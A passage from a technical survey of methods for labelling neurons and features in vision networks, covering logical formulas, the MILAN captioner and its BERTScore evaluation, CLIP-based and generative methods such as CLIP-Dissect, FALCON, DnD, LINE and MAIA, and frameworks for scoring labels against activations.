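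Exclusions make this harder because their effect depends on their position. The full label for neuron 25, which Mu and Andreas read as "empty corridors", starts with "corridor", adds saunas, lifts, basements and several other places, excludes door frames, and then adds "corridor" again. Since "corridor" covers whole images, the second mention restores the door frames in corridors that the exclusion removed, while the door frames in saunas stay out. Few people would work this out in their heads. Together, the seven concepts after the first three improve the IoU by only 0.004.

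An exclusion in a formula also doesn't establish that the neuron ignores the excluded concept. Mu and Andreas describe neuron 106 as a detector of sports fields "except football fields". When the search excluded football fields, the IoU was about 0.16. At that level, the condition for AND NOT allows the search to exclude any region where the neuron fires at less than about 14% of locations, and 14% is still more than 25 times the neuron's average rate. The neuron may well ignore football fields, but the formula doesn't show this. La Rosa and Gilpin found the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", but no image in the dataset has a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion is untested for ball pits.

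Makinwa and colleagues let the formula length vary to avoid needless concepts. Their search still ranks formulas by IoU, but it stops when an extra concept fails to improve Detection Accuracy. Under this rule, 245 of the 512 neurons in ResNet-18 kept a single word. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged the word a fair summary of the longer formula for 179 of them. In the other 66 cases, the search had failed to find a longer formula with better Detection Accuracy. So a short label can replace a long one without much loss if the vocabulary has the right general word.

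The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" has an IoU of 0.12, twice the average for single-concept labels. Mu and Andreas interpreted the neuron as detecting "vertical rails". The search could neither propose nor score that reading because it had no mask for rails. Someone else might look at the same pictures and think the neuron detects any set of parallel stripes. The formula's IoU is the same under both readings, but testing the neuron on photographs of railings and of striped wallpaper would help to decide between them.

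A person had to name what the concepts share for all 28 neurons in the second group of the manual inspection, over a fifth of the sample. Another example from the same layer is neuron 14, whose ten concepts include a boxing ring, a corral, indoor bleachers, a parking garage and a horse. Mu and Andreas interpret it as "fences/horizontal lines". The formula presumably includes the horse because horses stand behind fences, but a reader with only the formula might take it for a sign of polysemanticity.

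In their appendix, Mu and Andreas print a reading of this kind above every formula, such as "dome-like things", "flat areas" or "debris". These readings are in effect captions, and most readers will remember them rather than the formulas. The paper does not test whether people understand a neuron better with the formula, the reading or both. One of its NeurIPS reviewers listed the lack of experiments with end users among its weaknesses.

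## Training a model to caption neurons

Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN, the captioner from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, by paying people to describe what activates about 20,000 neurons and training a model to imitate the descriptions. They then used MILAN to caption neurons that nobody had described.

### How MILAN chooses a caption

MILAN uses two learned models. A captioning model estimates *p(d | E)*, the probability that a person shown the exemplar set *E* would describe it with the words *d*. A language model estimates *p(d)*, the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. In principle, the best caption is the one with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the exemplar set:

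$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

PMI is high when people would use a caption much more often for this neuron than for neurons in general. The caption "objects" is true of most exemplar sets, so its PMI is low. By Bayes' rule, PMI equals log *p(E | d)* − log *p(E)*, and *p(E)* is the same for every caption of a given neuron. The caption with the highest PMI is therefore the one that makes the neuron's exemplar images most probable.

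Pure PMI tends to produce clumsy English, because subtracting log *p(d)* penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty with a weight, λ, which they set to 0.2:

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the neuron's exemplar set of 15 images.
2. Run a beam search on the captioning model, building captions word by word and keeping the 50 most probable at each step.
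3. Use the language model to compute log *p(d)* for each of the 50 finished captions.
4. Return the caption with the highest score.

An invented example shows what the reranking does. Suppose a neuron's top images show brown rivers, and the 50 candidates include these two:

| Caption | Log-probability given the images | Log-probability for any neuron | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
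| water | −4 | −5 | −4 | −3.0 |
| muddy river water | −5 | −12 | −5 | −2.6 |

At λ = 0, MILAN would return "water", because people are about 2.7 times as likely to describe these images as "water" than as "muddy river water". But "muddy river water" is about 1,100 times rarer than "water" as a description of neurons in general. Setting λ to 0.2 shrinks this factor to about 4, which is still more than 2.7, so MILAN returns the more specific caption. It would do so at any λ above 1/7.

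The penalty on common captions favours specific ones, but also unusual ones that are false. Suppose the candidates also included "otters in a river", with log-probabilities of −6.5 and −20. This caption would score −2.5, the best of the three, although the captioning model gives it a probability about 12 times lower than "water". The penalty also tends to favour longer captions, since every added word lowers *p(d)*. The small λ limits this risk, and so does the beam, which only passes on captions that are already fairly probable under the captioning model. However, reranking cannot recover a good caption that is not among the 50 in the beam.

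MILAN's captions are plainer than people's. In the tests on new neurons, they averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions. They used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600.

### What people wrote about the top images

Training MILAN required descriptions of what the highlighted regions of several pictures have in common. Existing collections of captioned photographs were little use, because each caption describes a whole scene in a single picture. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected new descriptions for neurons from seven networks and called the dataset MILANNOTATIONS.

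| Network | What it does | Neurons, ImageNet version | Neurons, Places365 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classifies images | 1,152 | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | classifies images | 3,904 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generates images | 3,744 | 4,992 |
| DINO | learns image features without labels | 1,200 | none |

These add up to 20,272 neurons, although the project's website gives the total as 17,000. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, described each neuron, which makes about 60,000 descriptions. The workers had passed a short test in which they chose the best description for two neurons. The instructions asked for one sentence summarising everything inside the highlighted regions, and warned that the regions might show several different things. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08.

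People often described the same images differently. For one ResNet152 neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may be reasonable summaries of the pictures, but only "long, thin objects" suggests that the neuron would fire on a pencil. Nobody tested whether it does. The captioning model trains on all three descriptions as equally good answers.

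### What the captioning model receives

The captioning model adapts Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 design for captioning single photographs. It has two parts:

- **The encoder** is ResNet101, an ImageNet classifier that the researchers left unchanged. It turns each of the 15 images into numerical features at five depths, from early layers that represent colours and edges to late ones that represent objects. At each depth, the model multiplies the features by the activation mask and adds them up, so that mainly the highlighted regions count. This gives one long vector per image.
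- **The decoder** is an LSTM, a type of network that handles sequences. It writes the caption one word at a time, and before each word it computes how much weight to give each of the 15 vectors. It stops after 15 words at most.

The model for *p(d)* is a separate LSTM trained only on the text of the descriptions.

MILAN uses the neuron's own network only to choose the images and produce the masks. It can therefore caption any neuron that has an exemplar set, whether the network classifies images or generates them. But two neurons with the same top images and masks will get the same caption, even if they respond differently to other images.

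Training therefore teaches the model to describe a neuron's top images as people do, which may or may not match what the neuron computes. It rewards descriptions that resemble the annotators', whether or not they predict the neuron's behaviour. If annotators tend to name the most familiar object in a set of pictures, a well-trained captioner will do the same.

### Measuring agreement with BERTScore

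To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues held back some neurons from training and compared MILAN's captions for them with the human descriptions. Counting shared words would be too crude a way to compare them. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same as "people like foreign cars", but older measures based on matching words rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer.

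BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which may be parts of words.) It then matches each word to the most similar word in the other text. If the human description consists of vectors *x<sub>i</sub>* and the caption of vectors *y<sub>j</sub>*, all of length 1, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i \cdot y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i x_i \cdot y_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

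*R* and *P* are usually called recall and precision, but here they compare two texts, not where a neuron fires. *R* is high if the caption covers everything in the human description, and *P* is high if the caption adds nothing else. For example, MILAN captioned one BigGAN neuron "Dog noses", where a person had written "noses". Suppose the similarity between the two uses of "noses" is 0.9, and that between "dog" and "noses" is 0.5. Then *R* is 0.9, *P* is the average of the two similarities, 0.7, and *F* is 0.79.

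Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human judgements of translations and image captions better than older measures did. They noticed that raw scores fall within a narrow range and suggested rescaling them so that 0 is the average for pairs of random sentences. The MILAN paper does not say whether its scores are rescaled. They probably are, since some of the other labels in its tests scored as low as 0.01.

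A caption can have a high BERTScore and still be wrong. MILAN captioned an AlexNet neuron "Diagonal lines" where a person had written "horizontal lines". At most one of these gives the right orientation, but the score is presumably quite high because the captions share a word and their other words are closely related.

### New architectures, datasets and tasks

A captioner is only useful if it works on networks that nobody has annotated. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by training MILAN on some of the seven networks and captioning neurons from others.

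| What changes | Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| Architecture | ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Architecture | convolutional networks | DINO (a transformer) | 0.34 |
| Dataset | ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Dataset | Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Task | classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| Task | BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

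When the training and test neurons came from the same network, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. The drop in score on a new network varied a lot. The average for ResNet152 fell only from about 0.32 to 0.28 when MILAN was trained on AlexNet instead, while the average for BigGAN fell from about 0.51 to 0.34 when MILAN was trained only on classifiers. The result for DINO is encouraging because its neurons belong to fully connected layers of a transformer, and the training data included no transformers.

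The penalty on common captions also helped. For each of the four classifiers, the researchers trained MILAN on the other six networks and tested it on that classifier. With the penalty, scores were between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 when they chose captions by *p(d | E)* alone. The gain was largest for the ImageNet version of ResNet152 (0.08) and only 0.01 for the Places365 version.

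A score of 0.3 is hard to judge. The human annotators agreed with each other less than that, with average BERTScores between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network. MILAN's higher score doesn't mean that it describes neurons better than people do, because a short, general caption can be moderately close to three descriptions that are far from one another. The scores may also depend on how the researchers combined the three descriptions.

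In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared several methods' labels with MILANNOTATIONS by textual similarity. They found that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than all of the methods. That label contains no information about any particular neuron, so a method can do well on this comparison by writing text that resembles a typical description. They concluded that the dataset is not a reliable basis for ranking methods.

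The transfer scores therefore show that MILAN's captions still resemble human descriptions on a new network, but not how often the captions are right. Hernandez and colleagues present these experiments as a sanity check on the learned models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable tool for interpretability.

### How the captions fail

The MILAN paper shows three failures, each with a different cause:

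| Network | Human description | MILAN's caption | Cause, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects | Noodle dishes | wrong generalisation |
| BigGAN | sea life | Similar color patterns | a concept missing from the training data |
| DINO | the crowd | Athletes | describing the context instead of the highlighted regions |

The objects MILAN called "noodle dishes" were brass instruments. It had presumably learned to associate shiny yellow curves with noodles, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the caption. MILAN also mislabelled brass instruments for a ResNet18 neuron, calling all of them flutes.

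The caption "similar color patterns" is safer but nearly useless. Almost any set of pictures that activates one neuron shares some colours, so it would be difficult to find an image that proved the caption wrong.

The "athletes" error may come from the encoder. In its late layers, the features at each position depend on a large part of the image, so masking them doesn't completely remove the surroundings. The researchers also intended the model to attend mostly, but not entirely, to the highlighted regions. The caption for a neuron that responds to spectators can therefore mention the players next to them. Someone who searched the captions for neurons that detect crowds would miss this neuron.

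MILAN can also leave out part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but its caption omits the cupcakes. In another case, a person wrote "fruit, insects, food" and MILAN wrote only "Food". Omissions like these make a polysemantic neuron seem to have a single meaning.

Some errors are easy to spot. One DINO neuron has the caption "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which breaks off because the decoder reached its limit of 15 words and punctuation marks. A wrong caption such as "Noodle dishes" is more likely to mislead, since it reads like a good label. The paper doesn't report how common either kind of error is.

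### One black box explaining another

People label neurons to understand what a trained network is doing, but MILAN's labels come from another trained network that nobody fully understands either. If the caption "noodle dishes" is wrong, the error could come from the choice of images, the human descriptions, the encoder or the decoder, and readers can't tell which from the caption. Errors in a formula are easier to trace, because anyone can look at the images where its mask and the neuron's differ.

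Hernandez and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that they screened the annotators and measured the captions' quality on new networks. They still call the captions "partial" and potentially "noisy", and say that MILAN should complement formal verification and careful expert review, not replace them.

This reply is reasonable, but it concedes most of the objection, because it treats a caption as a hypothesis that someone has to check. Checking a single neuron is often easy. A person who looks at the 15 images can see immediately that they show trumpets and not noodles, without understanding the captioner. However, this only checks the caption against the exemplar set, and it is impractical for every neuron in a large network. A practical compromise is to use the captions as a search index and inspect only the neurons they pick out, as Hernandez and colleagues did to find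 neurons that detect faces. Inspection removes false hits, but it can't recover a face-detecting neuron whose caption doesn't mention faces.

The objection also applies to formulas whose concept masks are drawn by a learned segmentation model, as in La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method, because errors in that model affect the formula's IoU. But people can inspect those masks concept by concept, whereas a trained captioner's errors are spread over all of its weights.

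### Trained captioners since MILAN

Researchers have since trained a few more captioners, with modest gains. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains only a small network that translates image features into a prompt for an existing language model, which then writes the text. The small network learns mainly from three million captioned web images, which are much easier to obtain than descriptions of neurons. DeViL takes its features directly from the network under study and can describe a single position in an image at different layers. At one position, it produced "a plate of food at the table" for an earlier layer of a ResNet-50 and "pizza on a wooden table" for the last convolutional layer.

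When Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS, its average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, an ordinary image captioner that, like DeViL, feeds image features into a pretrained language model, scored 0.381. Most of DeViL's small improvement over MILAN therefore probably comes from using a better language model, not from anything specific to neurons.

*MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) keeps MILAN's general design but changes how the decoder weights the images. It adds the results of three attention mechanisms, each of which computes those weights differently, in the hope of handling longer descriptions better. For one neuron, the human description included the tops of buildings, windows, the middle of a pizza and several other things. MILAN's caption was "Roofs and roofs", and MAMI's was "Pizza and roofs".

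MAMI scored only slightly higher than MILAN, with a BERTScore of 0.481 against 0.473 on the three Places365 networks combined. Fauzulhaq and colleagues used only these networks because the ImageNet part of the data was unavailable to them, and they retrained MILAN on their own split of the data. On each network separately, at least one of the single attention mechanisms scored higher than the combination. Retraining alone had a much larger effect than the new design. MILAN's score on AlexNet was 0.40 in their experiments, compared with 0.47 in the original paper. The gain of 0.008 could easily be noise, and they report no repeated runs that would rule this out.

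There seems to have been little further work on captioners trained on descriptions of neurons. Bai and colleagues argue that MILAN is brittle because it learned from a fairly small dataset, and that it cannot easily benefit from better general models. Their own method combines existing models without training any. More recent systems do the same. *LINE* (2026) describes its method as training-free, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gets its candidate labels from InternVL, a family of general-purpose models that take images and text.

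## Captioning vision neurons with general-purpose models

Captioners that combine existing models benefit from the huge collections of images and text those models learned from. Some select words from a list, some write a phrase, and some write several candidate phrases and test them on new images.

### Picking a word with CLIP-Dissect

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce vectors, and training on captioned images made the two vectors similar when the text fits the image. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image, without annotated masks. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used this to label neurons. Their method takes the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It has three steps:

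1. Use CLIP to compute the similarity between every word and every image.
2. Run the images through the network and record the neuron's mean activation on each.
3. Score each word by how well it fits the images that activate the neuron most, and return the best one.

The scoring function, SoftWPMI, is a relative of MILAN's:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_{x} \log\bigl(1 + m(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

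Here *p(t | x)* is the probability CLIP assigns to word *t*, out of the whole list, for image *x*. The weight *m(x)* is the assumed probability that image *x* is a true example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all other images. The last term, with λ = 1, penalises words that also fit the top images of the layer's other neurons.

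Keeping *m(x)* slightly below 1 stops a single odd image from ruling out a good word, because with *m(x)* = 1 the word could lose an unlimited number of points on that image. As it is, the word loses at most 6.2 points (minus the natural logarithm of 0.002) if the top image doesn't show the concept at all, and at most 3.5 if the hundredth image doesn't.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where training ties each neuron to one known class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect got 95.0% right. A version that treated the top 28 images as definite examples got 87.0%, and plain cosine similarity got 15.9%, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. This test is easy because each neuron has one correct name and that name was on the list. The researchers judged the label a good match for 65.5%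 of 500 neurons in various layers.

CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that are absent from the images it uses. When Oikarinen and Weng ran it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures without dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a neuron for great white herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A formula search could not do this, because a concept that is absent from the images has an IoU of 0. But nobody can check such a label by looking at the neuron's top images.

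CLIP-Dissect mislabels a neuron when the word list has no suitable word, because it still assigns the nearest one. CLIP may also do badly on specialised material such as astronomical images, which can lead to wrong labels. Because CLIP-Dissect compares whole images and ignores where in them the neuron fires, the word may describe a different part of the picture. Oikarinen and Weng consider this the method's main limitation compared with earlier work.

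On one graphics card, the method labelled 3,904 neurons from five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes. MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection took over four hours, and Mu and Andreas's formula search took well over 14 hours.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Linear Explanations, the weighted-sum method that Oikarinen and Weng published in 2024, also selects from a list. But it returns several concepts with weights, which together predict the neuron's activation on an image:

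$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

*P(c<sub>i</sub> | x)* is the probability that image *x* contains concept *c<sub>i</sub>*. The method finds the concepts and their weights as follows:

1. Estimate this probability for every concept and image, either from the dataset's own labels or with SigLIP. SigLIP resembles CLIP but judges each concept separately, so "dog" and "grass" can both be likely in one picture.
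2. Fit weights that predict the neuron's mean activation on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short label one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most.
4. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another one would add too little, and return the chosen concepts with weights fitted to them alone.

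One of the resulting labels begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". In the SigLIP version, labels for ResNet-50's last group of layers had 4.7 concepts on average.

A weighted sum falls between a formula and a caption. Like a formula, it uses named concepts and makes an exact prediction that a program can score, but it also expresses degree. The formula "dog OR cat" treats the two animals alike, while "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts a stronger response to dogs.

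The drawback is that concepts can only add to or subtract from each other. Suppose a neuron fires when grass and an animal appear together, but not for either alone. No weights for "grass" and "animal" can reproduce this, but the formula "grass AND animal", applied to whole images, can. The weights can also mislead when two concepts nearly always appear together, because the fit may assign the weight to either one.

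For ResNet-50, the sums' predictions had a correlation of 0.377 with the real activations, compared with 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. Most of this advantage comes from combining concepts, since the correlation was only 0.241 when Linear Explanations could use just one. Still, the sums are far from complete. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always using the neuron's average activation, the SigLIP version scored 0.073.

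Each label takes about four seconds to compute, after a one-off half hour to run SigLIP on the images.

### FALCON and its contrasting images

Captions written only from a neuron's top images often mention things that the images share by accident. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, addressed this with FALCON, which also looks at similar images that do not activate the neuron. Its inputs are the network, a set of unlabelled images and LAION-400M, a huge collection of captions from the web. It works in five steps:

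1. Collect the images that activate the neuron above a threshold.
2. Crop each image to the region that most affects the neuron, using GradCAM, a method that finds such regions from the network's gradients.
3. Use CLIP to find the five web captions closest to each crop.
4. Split the captions into words, drop empty ones such as "photo", and score the rest.
5. Find images that resemble the top ones in the layer's other neurons but on which this neuron's activation is below average. Caption them too, and delete any word that they share with the top images.

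The score of a word *w* is the average, over the top images, of the highest similarity among the captions that contain it:

$$\mathrm{WordScore}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{q \in T} \max_p C^{w}_{q,p}$$

*T* is the set of top images, and *C* is the CLIP similarity between crop *q* and its caption *p*, or 0 if the caption doesn't contain *w*. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08. If matching captions typically have a similarity of about 0.35, a word can pass even if it appears in the captions for only a quarter of the images.

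In one example, the top images show komondors, white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words are "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrasting images also show white dogs, so FALCON deletes "white" and "dog" and returns the other four words. The contrasting images provide the counterexamples that MILAN's exemplar set lacks. But the output is a loose set of words, and readers have to work out whether the neuron responds to komondors or to anything shaggy.

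The contrast depends on finding suitable images, and the dataset has none for some neurons. A bad caption for a contrasting image can also delete a correct word.

Kalibhat and colleagues apply FALCON only to neurons that more than ten images strongly activate, which were about 20% of those they examined. Some of these neurons still had no visible theme, such as one that fires on both mushrooms and water towers. The researchers found that images which activate two such neurons together were often more coherent, so they also labelled pairs and groups. In a study with paid raters, FALCON's top five words had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. These figures measure how well the words match people's judgements of the images, not the neuron's firing, and they cover only neurons that FALCON could label. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron captions, reports that FALCON could be applied only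 to layers 2 to 4 of ResNet18.

### Writing candidates and testing them

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), by Bai and colleagues, writes phrases instead of choosing words. It needs only the network and some unlabelled images:

1. Add crops of the most activating images to the dataset, so that small details can count as images of their own.
2. Take the images and crops that now activate the neuron most, and caption each one with BLIP, a general image captioner.
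3. Ask a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for five phrases that summarise what most of the captions have in common.
4. Generate ten pictures of each phrase with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
5. Run the 50 pictures through the network and choose a phrase according to how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

The test can catch a phrase that fits the top images only by coincidence. If a neuron responds to nets but its top images all show fishing boats, pictures of nets should activate it more than pictures of boats. This works only if "nets" is among the five phrases.

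Activation isn't the only thing that counts in the last step. DnD ranks the phrases by the activation of their five best pictures, then computes

$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - \mathrm{rank}_j) \times E_j$$

where *N* is the number of phrases and *E<sub>j</sub>* is the CLIP similarity between the pictures of phrase *j* and the neuron's original top images. Suppose "nets" ranks first with a similarity of 0.60 and "fishing boats" ranks second with 0.85. Their scores are 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 and 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so DnD returns "fishing boats". The similarity term guards against strange generated pictures, but it also pulls the choice back towards the images that the test was meant to go beyond.

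Bai and colleagues had paid raters compare labels for 800 neurons in ResNet-50. The raters chose DnD's label as the best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time, and gave them average ratings of 4.15 and 3.67 out of 5. They saw only the ten most activating images, as chosen by DnD, so these results do not measure precision or how well the labels fit weaker activations. In a smaller study, the testing step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97. It made no difference in the first group of layers. In the second group, it replaced the label "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings" for one neuron.

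Errors can enter at every stage. A crop may be hard to recognise, BLIP may miss the relevant detail, and the summary may be too broad. *LINE* attributes vague DnD labels such as "various perched creatures" to the crops, and questions whether cropping is a good idea.

The choice of images also affects the labels. Bai and colleagues applied DnD to a classifier of satellite photographs, using both satellite and everyday images. DnD labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy on any class, so the researchers concluded that the neurons were irrelevant to the task. Probably the neurons hardly fire on satellite photographs, and the label describes how they respond to everyday pictures, which the classifier was not designed for.

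### Using failed tests to write better labels

DnD tests its candidates only once, whereas LINE repeats the cycle and uses earlier results to propose each new candidate. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that best match the neuron and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score.

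For one neuron, LINE started with class names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. With twice as many rounds, labels kept improving until about round 15.

The search can fail if its starting names are unrelated to the right one. *LINE* gives this as part of the reason its method never found "graduation attire" for one neuron. For a polysemantic neuron, the search may follow one meaning and miss the others. Concepts that the image generator can't draw, such as "weighted axis", get misleading scores. Generating the images takes 88% of the computing time.

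MAIA gives a model more freedom to choose its own experiments. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) equip a vision-language model with tools to find a neuron's top images, generate new images, edit existing ones and summarise the results. According to their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, the agent combines these tools by writing Python programs. It forms a hypothesis about the neuron, runs experiments and revises the description. If a neuron seems to detect grass near animals, such an agent could edit the animals out of a picture and see whether the activation drops. LINE's loop cannot do this because it only generates new pictures.

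This freedom also makes mistakes harder to trace. The agent may test only pictures that fit its first idea, or an edit may change more than intended. Each description depends on a different series of experiments, so some neurons may be tested more thoroughly than others.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o and paid about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. These totals include repeat runs for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, which got no description the first time. At that rate, labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300. They also tried three open models, which failed to write working code or lost track of the images. OpenMAIA, a 2025 version designed for open models, may have reduced these problems.

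### Finding a feature that nobody listed

These methods differ in where their words come from, and this limits what they can find:

| Method | Source of the words | Output | Test on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | a word list | one word | none |
| Linear Explanations | class names, Broden labels and 6,800 nouns | weighted concepts | none |
| FALCON | captions from the web | a set of words | none |
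| DnD | a captioner and a language model | a phrase | once |
| LINE | class names, then a language model | a word or phrase | every round |
| MAIA | a vision-language model | a description | as the agent decides |

A method that selects labels from a list cannot return one that isn't on it, though a longer list helps. When Oikarinen and Weng increased CLIP-Dissect's list from 3,000 to 20,000 words, the average similarity between its labels and the true class names rose from 0.42 to 0.53. FALCON effectively has a far longer list, since almost any common word appears somewhere in its web captions. But neither method can compose a new phrase, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

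Captioning methods can name a feature that different objects share, but they may miss it. For example, Mu and Andreas describe a neuron for vertical rails with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". DnD would caption each picture separately, perhaps as a baby's bed, a bus and a building. If no caption mentions rails, the language model cannot identify them by summarising the captions, and might write "urban objects" instead. A captioner that processes all the pictures together, as MILAN does, is more likely to identify the rails.

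Testing alone doesn't find new features either. A test could show that pictures of urban objects don't activate the neuron much, but someone or something still has to suggest that the neuron responds to rails. LINE and MAIA have an advantage here because they can use the results of a failed test to propose another label.

The best evidence for this comes from *LINE*. For 25% of neurons on average, a label proposed by the language model beat all 1,000 ImageNet class names. This shows that the list of class names was too short, but not that a longer list would lack the new labels. A large enough list of English words would include "weightlifting", for example. A harder test would count how often the winning label is a phrase that no word list contains, and check whether that phrase predicts the neuron's activations better than the best single word.

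BLIP can describe only what is in a neuron's top images, so it would not mention herons if the dataset had no birds, whereas CLIP-Dissect found herons with such a dataset. LINE and MAIA can avoid this limit by generating images that the dataset lacks.

### Labelling thousands of features in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active on any input. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues expect captioners based on language models to do better on these features than on ordinary neurons, because a feature's top images should represent it more fully, but their comparison did not test this.

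Cost matters more for features because there are so many of them. If MAIA cost as much per feature as per neuron, labelling 10,000 features would cost between $6,500 and $11,600. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls the agent impractical for thousands of features. It reports that researchers typically name features in a single cheap pass, by matching the top inputs to a vocabulary or using a trained captioner.

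Another option is to show the top examples to a general-purpose model and ask for a caption. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) use the same method for features in models that handle images and text. They send the five examples that most activate a feature to a model, which completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". A model then labels each example in a new set as fitting the description or not. The set mixes further activating examples with random ones, and the score is F1, which combines precision and recall. In early results, adding heatmaps of the model's attention raised F1 by about 0.2.

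This check is better than none, but random examples are easy to reject. A description such as "dogs" would score well for a feature that responds only to komondors, because few random pictures contain any dog. Contrasting examples like FALCON's, such as pictures of other white dogs, would expose the mistake.

AnyBottle suggests first selecting the few features that a classifier needs, which makes it practical to label them with a resource-intensive agent such as MAIA. This suits someone who wants to explain one classifier's decisions, but not someone searching a whole network for an unexpected feature, because they need the labels before they know which features matter.

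## Scoring a label against the neuron's activations

Unlike a caption, a formula comes with a mask to compare with the neuron's activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues solve this problem by treating every label as a claim about where a concept is present. They show that the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies can all be described this way.

The framework uses two vectors, each with one number for every input in the probing dataset. The activation vector contains the neuron's activation on each input, and the concept vector contains the probability that the labelled concept is present. The label's score is some measure of how similar the two vectors are.

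An "input" can be a whole image, a single pixel or a word in a text, and this choice affects the score. If a neuron fires on one wheel in every picture of a bus, the label "bus" fits perfectly when the inputs are whole images but poorly when they are pixels. Scores are comparable only if they use the same metric, kind of input, dataset and source for the concept vector.

Some evaluations don't fit the framework. MILAN's BERTScore, for example, doesn't use the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider comparisons with a person's description unreliable, because such comparisons rely on the assumption that each neuron has one correct description.

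### Where the concept vector comes from

For a formula, a program can fill in the concept vector from the dataset's annotations, but these contain mistakes. If the annotators overlooked a pond, the label "water" gets a lower score for a neuron that fires on the pond.

To score a caption such as "muddy river", a person or a model has to decide where the phrase applies. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often people get this wrong in their study of crowd-sourced scoring. They chose five neurons with clear labels such as "lizard" and had nine paid workers judge each of 300 images. About 13% of the answers were wrong.

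Errors at this rate can swamp a rare concept. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, and one worker judges each image. At an error rate of 13%, the workers mark about 44 of the lizards, but also about 6,500 images without one. Even if the neuron fires on exactly the 50 lizards, its correlation with the workers' answers is only 0.07. (This assumes that errors are equally likely on every image. In practice, people probably make more of them on pictures of newts than on pictures of buses.)

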